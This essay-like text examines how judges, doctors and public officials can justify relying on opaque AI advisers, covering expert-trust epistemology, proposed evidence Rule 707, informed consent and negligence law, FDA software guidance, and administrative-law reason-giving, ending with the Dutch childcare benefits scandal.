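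Goldman accepts that a novice often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true. But the novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other ignores them, which is some indication of who knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may reflect only a polished style. This evidence is very weak when it comes from a language model, which can argue either side just as fluently. A debate between two models may be more informative, and researchers have designed formal protocols for this.

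Credentials such as degrees and licences are one form of qualified people's opinion of an expert. Language models do well in professional examinations, but a pass is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. A medical student who can answer questions about spinal injuries can normally also read a chart and notice that a page is missing, because people who have one of these abilities tend to have the others. A model's abilities can be much more uneven, so an independent evaluation of the model on the particular task is better evidence than any examination result.

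Goldman's novice can often detect bias without technical knowledge, for instance by finding out who paid the expert. An AI adviser's supplier has a financial interest in keeping the benefits office as a customer, and the office may care more about the cost of wrongful approvals than about wrongful refusals. The request can also introduce bias, as it did in the 3M case. This bias is easy to spot if someone discloses the prompts, but bias from training leaves no such record.

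Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. In his example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. An AI adviser can build up a far longer record than any human witness, and for tasks like predicting the weather that record is excellent evidence. Benefits decisions are harder to check, because the office learns of a wrongful refusal mainly when a claimant appeals, and many claimants are too ill or discouraged to do so. A model could therefore have an impressive record even if it wrongly refused many people who never appealed.

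### Whether two models give two opinions

The value of agreement among experts as evidence depends on their independence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once a novice knows what the guru thinks, the agreement of a thousand followers gives the novice no further evidence, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Another person's agreement supports a claim only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

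Suppose half of all benefits claims are invalid and a model judges 80% of claims correctly, with errors equally common in both directions. Of every 100 claims it recommends refusing, 80 will be invalid and 20 valid. The office then runs these 100 claims through a second model that is also 80% accurate. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, it will recommend refusing 64 of the invalid claims and 4 of the valid ones, so 94% of the 68 joint refusals will be correct. If it shares half of the first model's mistakes, the models will agree on refusing 70 invalid claims and 10 valid ones, and 87.5% of those refusals will be correct. If it is an exact copy, the models will agree on all 100 refusals, and only 80% will be correct.

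Two copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually chooses words with some randomness. Asking several times can therefore catch an occasional slip, but not an error the model makes consistently, such as treating gaps in medical records as a sign of dishonesty. Five matching answers could make a judge much more confident without giving her any new evidence about that kind of error.

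Models from different companies are more independent than copies of the same model, but less independent than a court might assume, because developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A court that consulted only the most accurate models might therefore get answers that were less independent than it expected.

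Human experts are not fully independent either. Courts treat two surgeons as two witnesses even though they may have learned from the same textbook. But the surgeons have seen different patients, and one of them can examine the claimant again. As the calculation shows, full independence isn't necessary if the court knows roughly how much overlap there is. Testers can measure the overlap between two AI models by running both on cases with known answers and counting shared mistakes. Without that measurement, a judge should count agreement between models as little more than one opinion. Disagreement is more useful, because if two models with similar training contradict each other, at least one is wrong and the question needs a closer look.

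### Intellectual due process

The American legal philosopher Scott Brewer doubts that indirect evidence about experts is good enough for a court. In "Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process" (1998), he considers a judge or juror who has to choose between scientists without understanding their science. She can look for contradictions, but capable experts on both sides will avoid obvious ones. Demeanour is a poor guide, since lawyers pick experts who perform well. Credentials often match, and where they differ she would need scientific knowledge to say whether a chair in toxicology should count for more than a career in epidemiology. So even if she chooses the right expert, she does so without a good reason.

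Brewer argues that due process requires non-arbitrary reasoning, as well as proper procedure, before a court takes away someone's liberty or property. Choosing one expert over another without understanding either is arbitrary, so Brewer concludes that whoever has the legal authority to decide must also be competent in the relevant science. This is expensive but possible for human expertise, since a court system could train some judges in epidemiology, for example. But no training would enable a judge to follow a calculation through the billions of numbers inside a language model, so Brewer's argument is even stronger against relying on AI advisers.

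The best reply is that people can have good reasons to trust a source without knowing the source's own reasons, as scientists constantly do. "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, describes a physics paper whose ninety-nine authors relied on one another for work they could not have done themselves. If such trust were arbitrary, much of physics would be arbitrary too. On this view, intellectual due process requires the judge to have sound grounds for trusting the expert, and to be able to state them so that others can examine them. A long record of correct results would meet that requirement even if she understood none of the method.

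This reply works for something like a laboratory drug test with a well-documented error rate. It does not help a judge who faces two confident witnesses with similar careers and no record to compare, the situation that troubled Brewer most. The same distinction applies to AI advisers. A program that matches fingerprints can have a record that anyone can check, but a model that recommends how to read "most days" in a statute cannot, because no later event will reveal the correct reading.

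### Proposed Rule 707

When an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 requires the court to examine whether her method is reliable. The rule does not clearly apply if a party presents the system's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who only "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Judge Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In 2025 it proposed Rule 707 to cover AI output presented without an expert.

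UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces an early form of the text, which was two sentences long. The first covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The court would have to find that the evidence met Rule 702's four requirements: it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The second exempted simple scientific instruments.

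The committee received 59 written comments by its February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected to the wording. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that machine-generated evidence, taken literally, includes a computer printout. One witness was "still at a loss" about which instruments counted as simple, according to testimony that U.S. Courts published for a January hearing.

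Other objections were more fundamental. Some commenters feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with machine output, which opponents cannot question. Others wanted standards written for machines rather than borrowed from a rule about human witnesses. The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, answered that courts would then judge the same output by two sets of standards, depending on whether an expert presented it. The Justice Department preferred no rule, because it thought the problem had yet to appear in court and judges already had the powers they needed. Federal public defenders said they were already seeing such evidence. One of them said that software that copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches those contents for patterns and infers relationships does an expert's work.

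In May 2026 the committee chose a revised draft for further study. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but in exceptional circumstances the court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee did not choose a stricter version that would also have required an expert at trial.

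The draft's explanatory note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This is close to the reply to Brewer, since it accepts proof of good results in place of an explanation. The note also concedes that nobody can cross-examine AI output, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume it is reliable. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to question. A warning does not solve that problem, because it does not help jurors decide whether a particular output is wrong.

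Rule 707 would govern only evidence that parties offer, so it would not apply to a judge who privately asks a language model for a recommendation. The federal evidence rules also generally do not apply at sentencing, which is when the judge in *Loomis* received the defendant's COMPAS scores.

The rule's prospects have worsened during 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June the committee's parent body left the rule for more study, and the drafters arranged to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers in October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules, amid disputes over the burden on litigators and how to define AI.

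## Medical decisions, consent and opaque tools

A judge writes one set of reasons for the parties, the appeal court and the public, but doctors explain their decisions at different times to people who need different information. Suppose that, before he claimed the allowance, the man with the spinal injury saw a surgeon about years of back pain. She was inclined to recommend more physiotherapy, but the hospital's software compared his records with those of past patients and recommended surgery, so she advised him to have the operation.

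The patient has to decide whether to let the surgeon operate. He needs to know how likely surgery is to help, what could go wrong and what else he could try. If the operation leaves him worse off, a court or a colleague reviewing the case will ask whether a competent surgeon could reasonably have given that advice. They need a record of what the surgeon knew, what the software recommended and how she checked it. A regulator has to decide whether companies may sell the software at all, so it needs to know how often the software is wrong, for which patients, and whether doctors are likely to notice.

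One explanation rarely works for everyone. A regulator can use an error rate averaged over 50,000 patients, but the man learns little from it about his own back. A kind, clear conversation may be all he needs, but a court will have nothing to examine unless the surgeon writes it down.

### Informed consent and *Montgomery*

Doctors generally need a patient's informed consent before treatment, meaning that the patient agrees after learning enough to make a real choice. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reports that American states divide roughly evenly between two standards for what doctors must disclose. Under the reasonable-physician standard, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in 1960, doctors must tell patients what a reasonable doctor would tell them in similar circumstances. Under the reasonable-patient standard, they must tell patients what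 a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The leading case for the reasonable-patient standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), about a young man whose surgeon had not warned him that back surgery carried a risk of paralysis.

The United Kingdom moved from the medical profession's standard to the patient's in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Mothers with diabetes have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because serious harm to the baby was rare and she believed most women would ask for a caesarean if warned. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. Other obstetricians testified that they would not have mentioned the risk either, and the Scottish courts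 rejected the claim on that basis.

The UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. For example, a slight risk of numb fingers might not matter to most people, but a surgeon should mention it to a pianist.

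In the back pain case, *Montgomery* clearly requires the surgeon to discuss the risk of nerve damage, the chance that the pain will continue, and the option of more physiotherapy. It is less clear whether she must also mention the software.

### Whether the software's role is a material fact

Cohen thinks American doctors usually don't have to tell patients that they used AI. A doctor's recommendation may draw on half-remembered lectures, a journal article and her last thirty patients, and nobody expects her to list them all. If the AI is another such input, a court is unlikely to require disclosure under either standard. Some states also limit the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures.

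He then looks for cases that might support the opposite view. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man had asked for a particular urologist, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated while he was off duty. New Jersey's highest court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. The comparison is stronger if a doctor adopts the software's recommendations automatically, because the patient then effectively has a different adviser from the one he chose. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a California doctor had not told a patient that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen, and the court required doctors to disclose personal interests that might affect their judgment. This precedent would be useful if a hospital had bought the software to save money.

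Opacity alone is a weaker argument for disclosure. Cohen argues that a doctor may have good evidence that software works even if she cannot explain how. He agrees that patients would want to know if their doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, but a doctor has no reason to believe that the toy works. He concludes that a patient's claim over non-disclosure is most plausible when the doctor misled a patient who asked about AI, when the software was especially opaque or had an outsized role, or when its purpose was to cut costs.

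The man's case is close to this boundary because the software changed the surgeon's mind, which a half-remembered lecture rarely does. If a second surgeon had disagreed with her, a reasonable patient would probably want to know before having an operation. *Montgomery* also gives the man a right to know about reasonable alternatives, and he could judge the alternative better if he knew that his surgeon had at first preferred it. The disagreement is therefore more likely to be a material fact than the mere use of software, which will soon be routine.

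English law may also require disclosure when the software is known to work badly for people like the patient. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that this may be a material risk under *Montgomery*, but that the position may be different if nobody has tested the software on the patient's group. That distinction follows the case law, which concerns specific risks, but it gives hospitals a bad incentive to avoid testing. If a hospital tests its software on patients with old spinal injuries, for example, it might discover a problem that it then has to disclose.

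Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare*, propose a procedure for hospitals in which the last step is to consider cost and consent. The hospital first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for using the system, then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, and weighs harms against benefits. It classes the system as standard, innovative or experimental. Software that drafts discharge summaries is in the lowest risk category and needs only monitoring and light supervision. A system that selects embryos for fertility treatment is in the highest, so it needs approval from a research ethics committee, continuous human oversight and further clinical studies.

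Allen and colleagues' method for weighing harms and benefits needs some correction. They calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty of the estimate, defined as one divided by confidence. If confidence falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk doubles, which is sensibly cautious. But they use the same formula for benefits, so the same fall in confidence doubles the expected benefit, whereas a cautious hospital would want weak evidence to reduce it. If the evidence is equally weak on both sides, the comparison between harms and benefits does not change.

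Their test for consent is whether the patient deals with the system directly. Their main example is Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would talk to patients about their operations in the weeks beforehand. Patients could accept it or ask for a human instead. A hospital could introduce a system that patients never encounter, such as an administrative one, without asking them. The rule is easy to apply but doesn't reflect what matters to patients. The man would have to agree to a chatbot that only reminded him not to eat before surgery, but apparently not to the software that changed his surgeon's mind, because he never used it.

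A doctor may have a moral duty to disclose the use of machine learning even if the law does not require it. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) distinguishes four arguments for such a duty: that the systems create risks to patients, that using them secretly violates patients' rights, that their use is material to the patient's decision, and that disclosure protects autonomy. If a system is unreliable, the risk to patients is a reason to tell them about it, but a stronger reason to stop using it.

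Even doctors who want to explain an AI system's advice may be unable to. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and highlights part of the scan. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, she realises that she doesn't know. Ankolekar suggests that patients mostly need to know what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. The surgeon could cover all of this in two minutes by telling the man that she had first favoured physiotherapy, that the software had recommended surgery, that its developers had tested it on few people with his kind of injury, and that he could reasonably choose either treatment.

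### Negligence and the more accurate machine

If the operation goes badly, the man may sue the surgeon for negligence. English courts compare a doctor with a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had neither given him relaxant drugs nor restrained him. Doctors disagreed about both precautions, and the hospital was not liable because it had followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted. Under *Bolitho* (1997), this opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject a customary practice that lacks one.

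A surgeon could be sued for following the software or for ignoring it. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better than doctors at a kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use them. Berz disagrees, at least where the only argument for using the machine is its average performance.

One of her reasons is that good results on a developer's data may not carry over to a particular hospital. She cites tests by Tanmoy Sarkar Pias and colleagues in which hospital prediction models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. She thinks certification does not solve this problem because the standards for AI are much less developed than those for drugs. With a drug, a doctor who has never read the trial results can still rely on the regulator having examined them.

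She also argues that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. That is true, and it helps a specialist with an excellent record. It helps other doctors much less, because negligence law generally holds them to the standard of a competent practitioner, whatever their own ability. A surgeon with poor diagnostic skills could hardly defend herself by showing that some of her colleagues outperform the software.

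Her strongest reason is that a system can be more accurate overall and still do worse for people with rare conditions or for ethnic minorities who were scarce in its training data. A duty to follow the more accurate adviser would then require doctors to accept worse care for some patients in return for better results on average. But human doctors also treat some groups worse than others, so a court would need to compare how well the system and the doctors perform for the patient's group, and figures for this seldom exist.

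Berz therefore proposes a framework with two stages. The first, pre-deployment transparency, requires that doctors know a system's intended purpose, where its data came from and how well it performs before a hospital adopts it. The second, post-deployment interpretability, requires that when the system gives advice about a patient, the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made that recommendation. A duty to use the system can arise only if a regulator has approved it, doctors have the information they need, and it has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the English health service. For a duty to follow its advice, doctors must also be able to interpret its output.

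Once a system meets these conditions, doctors should normally use it and be able to explain any departure. A good explanation would be that the patient refused or that his case fell outside the system's intended scope, but not that the doctor felt a general unease about computers. Doctors who follow an endorsed system are usually acting reasonably, but Berz expects them to investigate further if its advice conflicts with other evidence, or if a grave decision depends on a recommendation with no apparent reason behind it. If an examination or laboratory test independently confirms the advice, a doctor can rely on it even though the system is opaque.

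Doctors may also draw the wrong conclusion from a number they understand. Berz describes a breast cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Suppose 1,000 women without symptoms take the test and 10 have cancer. The test will flag 9 of those 10, but also about 89 of the other 990. A woman with a positive result therefore has only about a 9% chance of having cancer, yet doctors often put the figure near 90%. Berz suggests that software should show which of the patient's features most influenced the estimate, how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient resembles the people in the training data.

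That proposal depends on the listed features being the ones that influenced the result. Most of the methods Berz recommends are post hoc explanations, which may not reflect how the software produced its result. A surgeon who receives a plausible but inaccurate explanation might be more confident in bad advice, and a court might judge the surgeon's conduct reasonable because of that explanation. Berz's framework would be safer if hospitals gave more weight to independent confirmation than to the software's explanations.

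Record-keeping may decide many cases. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed in a duty to keep evidence. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had not measured noise levels as the law required, so the Court of Appeal assessed a former employee's deafness claim more favourably. Berz thinks a hospital might be treated similarly if it fails to keep an AI system's outputs, or any note of how its doctors weighed them. This gives the surgeon a practical reason to write down that she changed her mind.

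Berz limits her analysis to systems that find patterns in medical data and excludes generative models such as chatbots. Her first stage is much harder to apply to a general chatbot, because its developer has not defined one medical purpose to test it against.

### How American regulators treat software that doctors can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published guidelines. It must support a professional's decision, not direct it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

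The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. One example, much like the surgeon's software, is a program that uses the history and findings of patients with chronic low back pain to recommend either conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it, even though it gives a single recommendation. The program would be a regulated device if it also analysed the patient's scan.

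To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state in plain language who should use the software, for which patients and with what information. They should describe the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether her patients resemble those studied. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing or unexpected. The FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. Developers may use other approaches that allow the same review, but trade secrecy does not excuse them from describing the basis of a recommendation.

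This requirement is demanding. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails because doctors cannot tell which information it takes from the records, whether the training and test data were independent and representative, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, fails because doctors cannot read the full studies or see which most closely match the patient. A similar program for cancer drugs passes because it provides the studies, summarises their strength, identifies the closest matches and explains its ranking.

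A large language model could easily produce a list of influential variables or matching studies, but the guidance includes no test of whether those variables or studies determined its answer. The guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods that a developer might describe. When the FDA issued an earlier version on 6 January, the law firm Covington complained that the agency had not addressed products such as medical chatbots for doctors.

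Software used for urgent decisions can still count as a medical device, however well its developer documents it. The FDA reasons that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software that warns of sepsis, for instance, remains a device. The agency also considers how much of the task the software automates, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. In 2022 the FDA considered urgency when judging whether software merely supports a decision. It now does so when judging whether a doctor can independently review the basis of a recommendation. Covington notes that this change made little practical difference and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

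The FDA's approach accounts for how urgent an illness is, but not for how busy the doctor is. Chronic back pain is not an emergency, so the FDA assumes that the surgeon has time to read about the software's data and studies. If she sees a patient every ten minutes, she may have no more time than a doctor treating sepsis. Experiments on how doctors respond to AI explanations also suggest that doctors may not always catch mistakes, even when they have the opportunity.

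Software that fails the test of independent review is regulated as a device, and the FDA can still allow its sale on other grounds. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which examines images of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a clinician having to interpret the image. The FDA relied partly on a trial with 900 participants. American law therefore accepts either reasons that a doctor can check or regulatory review of the product. Similarly, the draft of Rule 707 would let a party prove low error rates when nobody can explain an AI system's result. But the FDA's review of a device is often less thorough than its review of a drug. It clears most AI devices as substantially equivalent to products already on the market, which does not always require a new clinical trial.

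### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London has made the best-known argument against requiring explanations of medical AI. In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), he points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine also has a poor record with treatments that made sense in theory. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it. Allen and colleagues make the same point about statins and paracetamol.

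A doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works, however, can still say why she is giving it to this patient: he has a headache, and trials show that aspirin relieves headaches. The surgeon using the software cannot explain why this patient should have surgery. A laboratory test is a closer comparison than aspirin, since doctors act on results without understanding the chemistry. But a doctor usually knows what a test measures, so she can recognise when something else, such as another medicine, might have distorted the result.

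In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The model's predictions were accurate under existing care, but patients might have died if a hospital had used them to decide whom to send home. The researchers found the error because they could read the model's rules. A trial in which the model guided treatment might also have exposed the error, but only after putting patients at risk.

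Another objection is that a drug trial, unlike a test of a general-purpose model, covers a fixed product and a specific use. The trial tests one compound at a set dose for a particular condition, and the pill sold next year will be chemically the same. A supplier may update a language model every few months, and doctors may ask it about anything from a rash to a rare cancer. Good results on chest pain last spring are weak evidence about the quality of its advice on spinal surgery today. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a suitable measure for a system that performs many tasks, including some it was not designed for.

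This objection is persuasive against casual use of chatbots, but less so against medical AI in general. A hospital can keep using one version of a model, restrict it to certain tasks and test it again after each update. London himself recommends limiting AI systems to tasks for which researchers have verified their accuracy. Trials don't fully determine how drugs are used either, because doctors may legally prescribe them for conditions that the regulator has not approved. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved conditions, and that most of those had little or no scientific support. Medicine tolerates a good deal of poorly supported practice, which may be a reason to demand better evidence for drugs as well as for AI.

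### What insisting on followable reasons could cost

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that suggests how much accuracy may be at stake. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests to gather the facts before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. Berz cites a separate result that Microsoft reported in 2025, in which the system scored up to 85% and experienced physicians, working without textbooks or colleagues, scored less than a quarter of that.

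Out of 100 very hard cases, then, the system would correctly diagnose about 47 more than the physicians. If hospitals ignored every diagnosis that their doctors could not have reached alone, they might lose all of that advantage. They would lose less of it if they only required doctors to be able to follow the reasons for a diagnosis, because checking a diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it. A physician who would never have considered a rare infection can order the test for it once the system suggests it, and the result gives her a reason she can explain to the patient and record in the notes. The advantage would be lost mainly when no confirming test exists or the patient is too ill to wait for one.

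The study is weaker evidence about ordinary practice than its percentages suggest. Cases in the *New England Journal* are chosen to be unusual, and each has a known diagnosis, so they cannot show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a passing virus. A simulated patient does not forget to mention a medicine or look much sicker than his test results indicate, and neither the system nor the physicians could examine him. Generalists would also normally refer very hard cases to specialists, who might have scored higher.

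Patients also need more than a correct diagnosis. The surgeon's software had to predict whether surgery would leave the man better off than physiotherapy, not diagnose his back problem. To test advice like that, a hospital would have to randomly assign some surgeons to work with the software and others to work without it, then compare their patients' pain a year or two later.

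## Government decisions, records and judicial review

A benefits claimant can't opt out of a decision the way a patient can refuse an operation, so the law lets the claimant ask a court to review it. Courts don't usually make government decisions again themselves, because a benefits office may issue 50,000 of them a year, and an environmental agency may set limits on soot in the air using models that no judge can follow.

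Administrative law controls officials mainly through the reasons they give for their decisions. Officials keep a record of the material they considered, state their grounds when they decide, and defend the decision in court on that record and those grounds. The judge checks whether the grounds are lawful and supported by the record, but does not redo the experts' work.

### Holding an agency to its own reasons

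The American rule that courts can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering a plan to reorganise it. The commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, citing court decisions about people who manage other people's money. The Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the refusal. The commission's lawyers had a better argument, based on the agency's experience of reorganisations, but the court would not consider it because the commission had not relied on it when it refused the conversion.

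The commission then adopted the better argument as its own reason and reached the same result, which the court upheld in 1947. The managers gained nothing from four years of litigation, but the rule makes the officials who hold the power justify its use, instead of leaving that to lawyers who want to win a case. If the benefits officer's letter relies only on the doctor's report, the office's lawyer can't later defend the refusal by pointing to an eight-month gap in the medical records.

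*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) shows how a court can test reasons without technical knowledge. American regulators had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Under a new administration, they cancelled the order in 1981 because carmakers planned to use belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court pointed out that the regulators had never explained why they did not require airbags alone, which drivers could not detach. It made this point without estimating how many lives airbags would save.

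According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the canonical test requires courts to set aside an agency's decision if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", if its explanation contradicts its own evidence, or if its conclusion is too implausible to attribute to expertise.

An officer who follows a model's advice and then writes a competent letter will often pass this test, because American judges rarely look behind stated reasons. The Supreme Court did in 2019, after the Commerce Department said it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The record showed that the commerce secretary had decided to add the question before his staff looked for another department to request it, so the court rejected the stated reason as contrived. An officer who accepts a model's score and then searches the file for a line to support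 it does something similar, though she may sincerely believe what she writes.

### Adopted reports and short reasons

In Canada's leading case, *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), an official had adopted an analyst's recommendation. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. Canada gives citizenship to nearly everyone born there, but not to children of foreign diplomats or of certain other employees of foreign governments. The analyst concluded in a report that this exception covered the children of spies, and the Registrar of Citizenship accepted the report and cancelled Vavilov's certificate. The Supreme Court treated the report as part of the registrar's reasons. It found the decision unreasonable because the analyst had not addressed strong signs, in the statute and in international treaties, that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity.

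Canadian judges now start from the official's reasons and ask whether the reasoning is coherent and fits the law and the facts. They cannot supply a better argument that the official could have made, and they expect fuller reasons when a decision could badly harm someone. If a benefits officer adopted a model's recommendation as the registrar adopted the report, a Canadian court would presumably look for reasons in the model's output, but a score of 0.83 contains no reasons.

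The right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons. Article 41 binds EU bodies, and national laws place similar duties on national officials. Authorities should normally give their reasons with the decision, because a person who learns them only in court has had to decide whether to sue without knowing them. The reasons can be short. In *Council v Bamba* (2012), the EU had frozen the assets of Nadiany Bamba, who ran a publishing group in Ivory Coast. It accused her of inciting hatred and spreading disinformation about the 2010 election. A lower court found this too vague, but the Court of Justice disagreed because she could tell what the EU accused her of and which newspaper it meant.

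### The British duty to inquire

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although statutes and court decisions require them in many situations. Claimants can also rely on a separate duty on officials to inform themselves before deciding. In 1976 a new Conservative council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to turn grammar schools into comprehensives. The education secretary could overrule the council only if it was acting unreasonably. He ordered it to carry out the plan, partly because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils fairly in the few weeks before term. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information he needed to answer it.

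Under the *Tameside* duty, whether the benefits refusal was lawful depends partly on what the officer knew about the model before she signed the letter. She might not have known that it had learned from the office's past refusals, or that nobody had measured its errors on spinal injuries. *AI in local decision making*, an article for councils by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where key inputs came from or how good they are. An officer with forty files can hardly investigate a model herself, so the duty makes more sense if it falls on the whole office, starting when it buys the system.

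The duty of inquiry is weaker than it sounds, because officials choose how far to inquire and courts generally intervene only if no reasonable official would have stopped where they did. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* places the duty within ordinary rationality review and examines whether claimants can use such rules against public bodies that fail to collect systemic information. Such failures are a problem with AI advisers, because an office that never checks a sample of its refusals can honestly say it knows of no errors. Courts may demand more when someone's liberty is at stake. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reads a recent case as placing the home secretary under a more onerous duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants.

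British asylum decisions could provide a test. The Home Office has tried one AI tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches its country guidance. In the Home Office's pilot, the first tool saved about 23 minutes per case, but about 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions, or of how far they discriminate. An official who reads only the summary cannot tell whether it is faulty, and reading the interview to check would use up the time saved.

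More specific rules may follow. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, has added automated decisions in the public sector to its programme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* describes a self-learning algorithm with which Dutch tax officials looked for possible fraud in childcare allowance claims during much of the 2010s. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. A civil servant then reviewed the flagged claims but was not told why the algorithm had flagged them.

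The official could only ask for general proof, such as contracts, invoices and bank statements. If the parents asked what was suspicious about their claim, she could not tell them, because she did not know. But she could usually find something wrong in a thick file, such as a missing signature or a small fee that the parents had not paid. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a family that had received €12,000 and could not prove it had paid €200 of its own share might have to repay the full €12,000.

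Appealing did not help much. Some parents who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The authority had wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state later offered each affected family at least €30,000.

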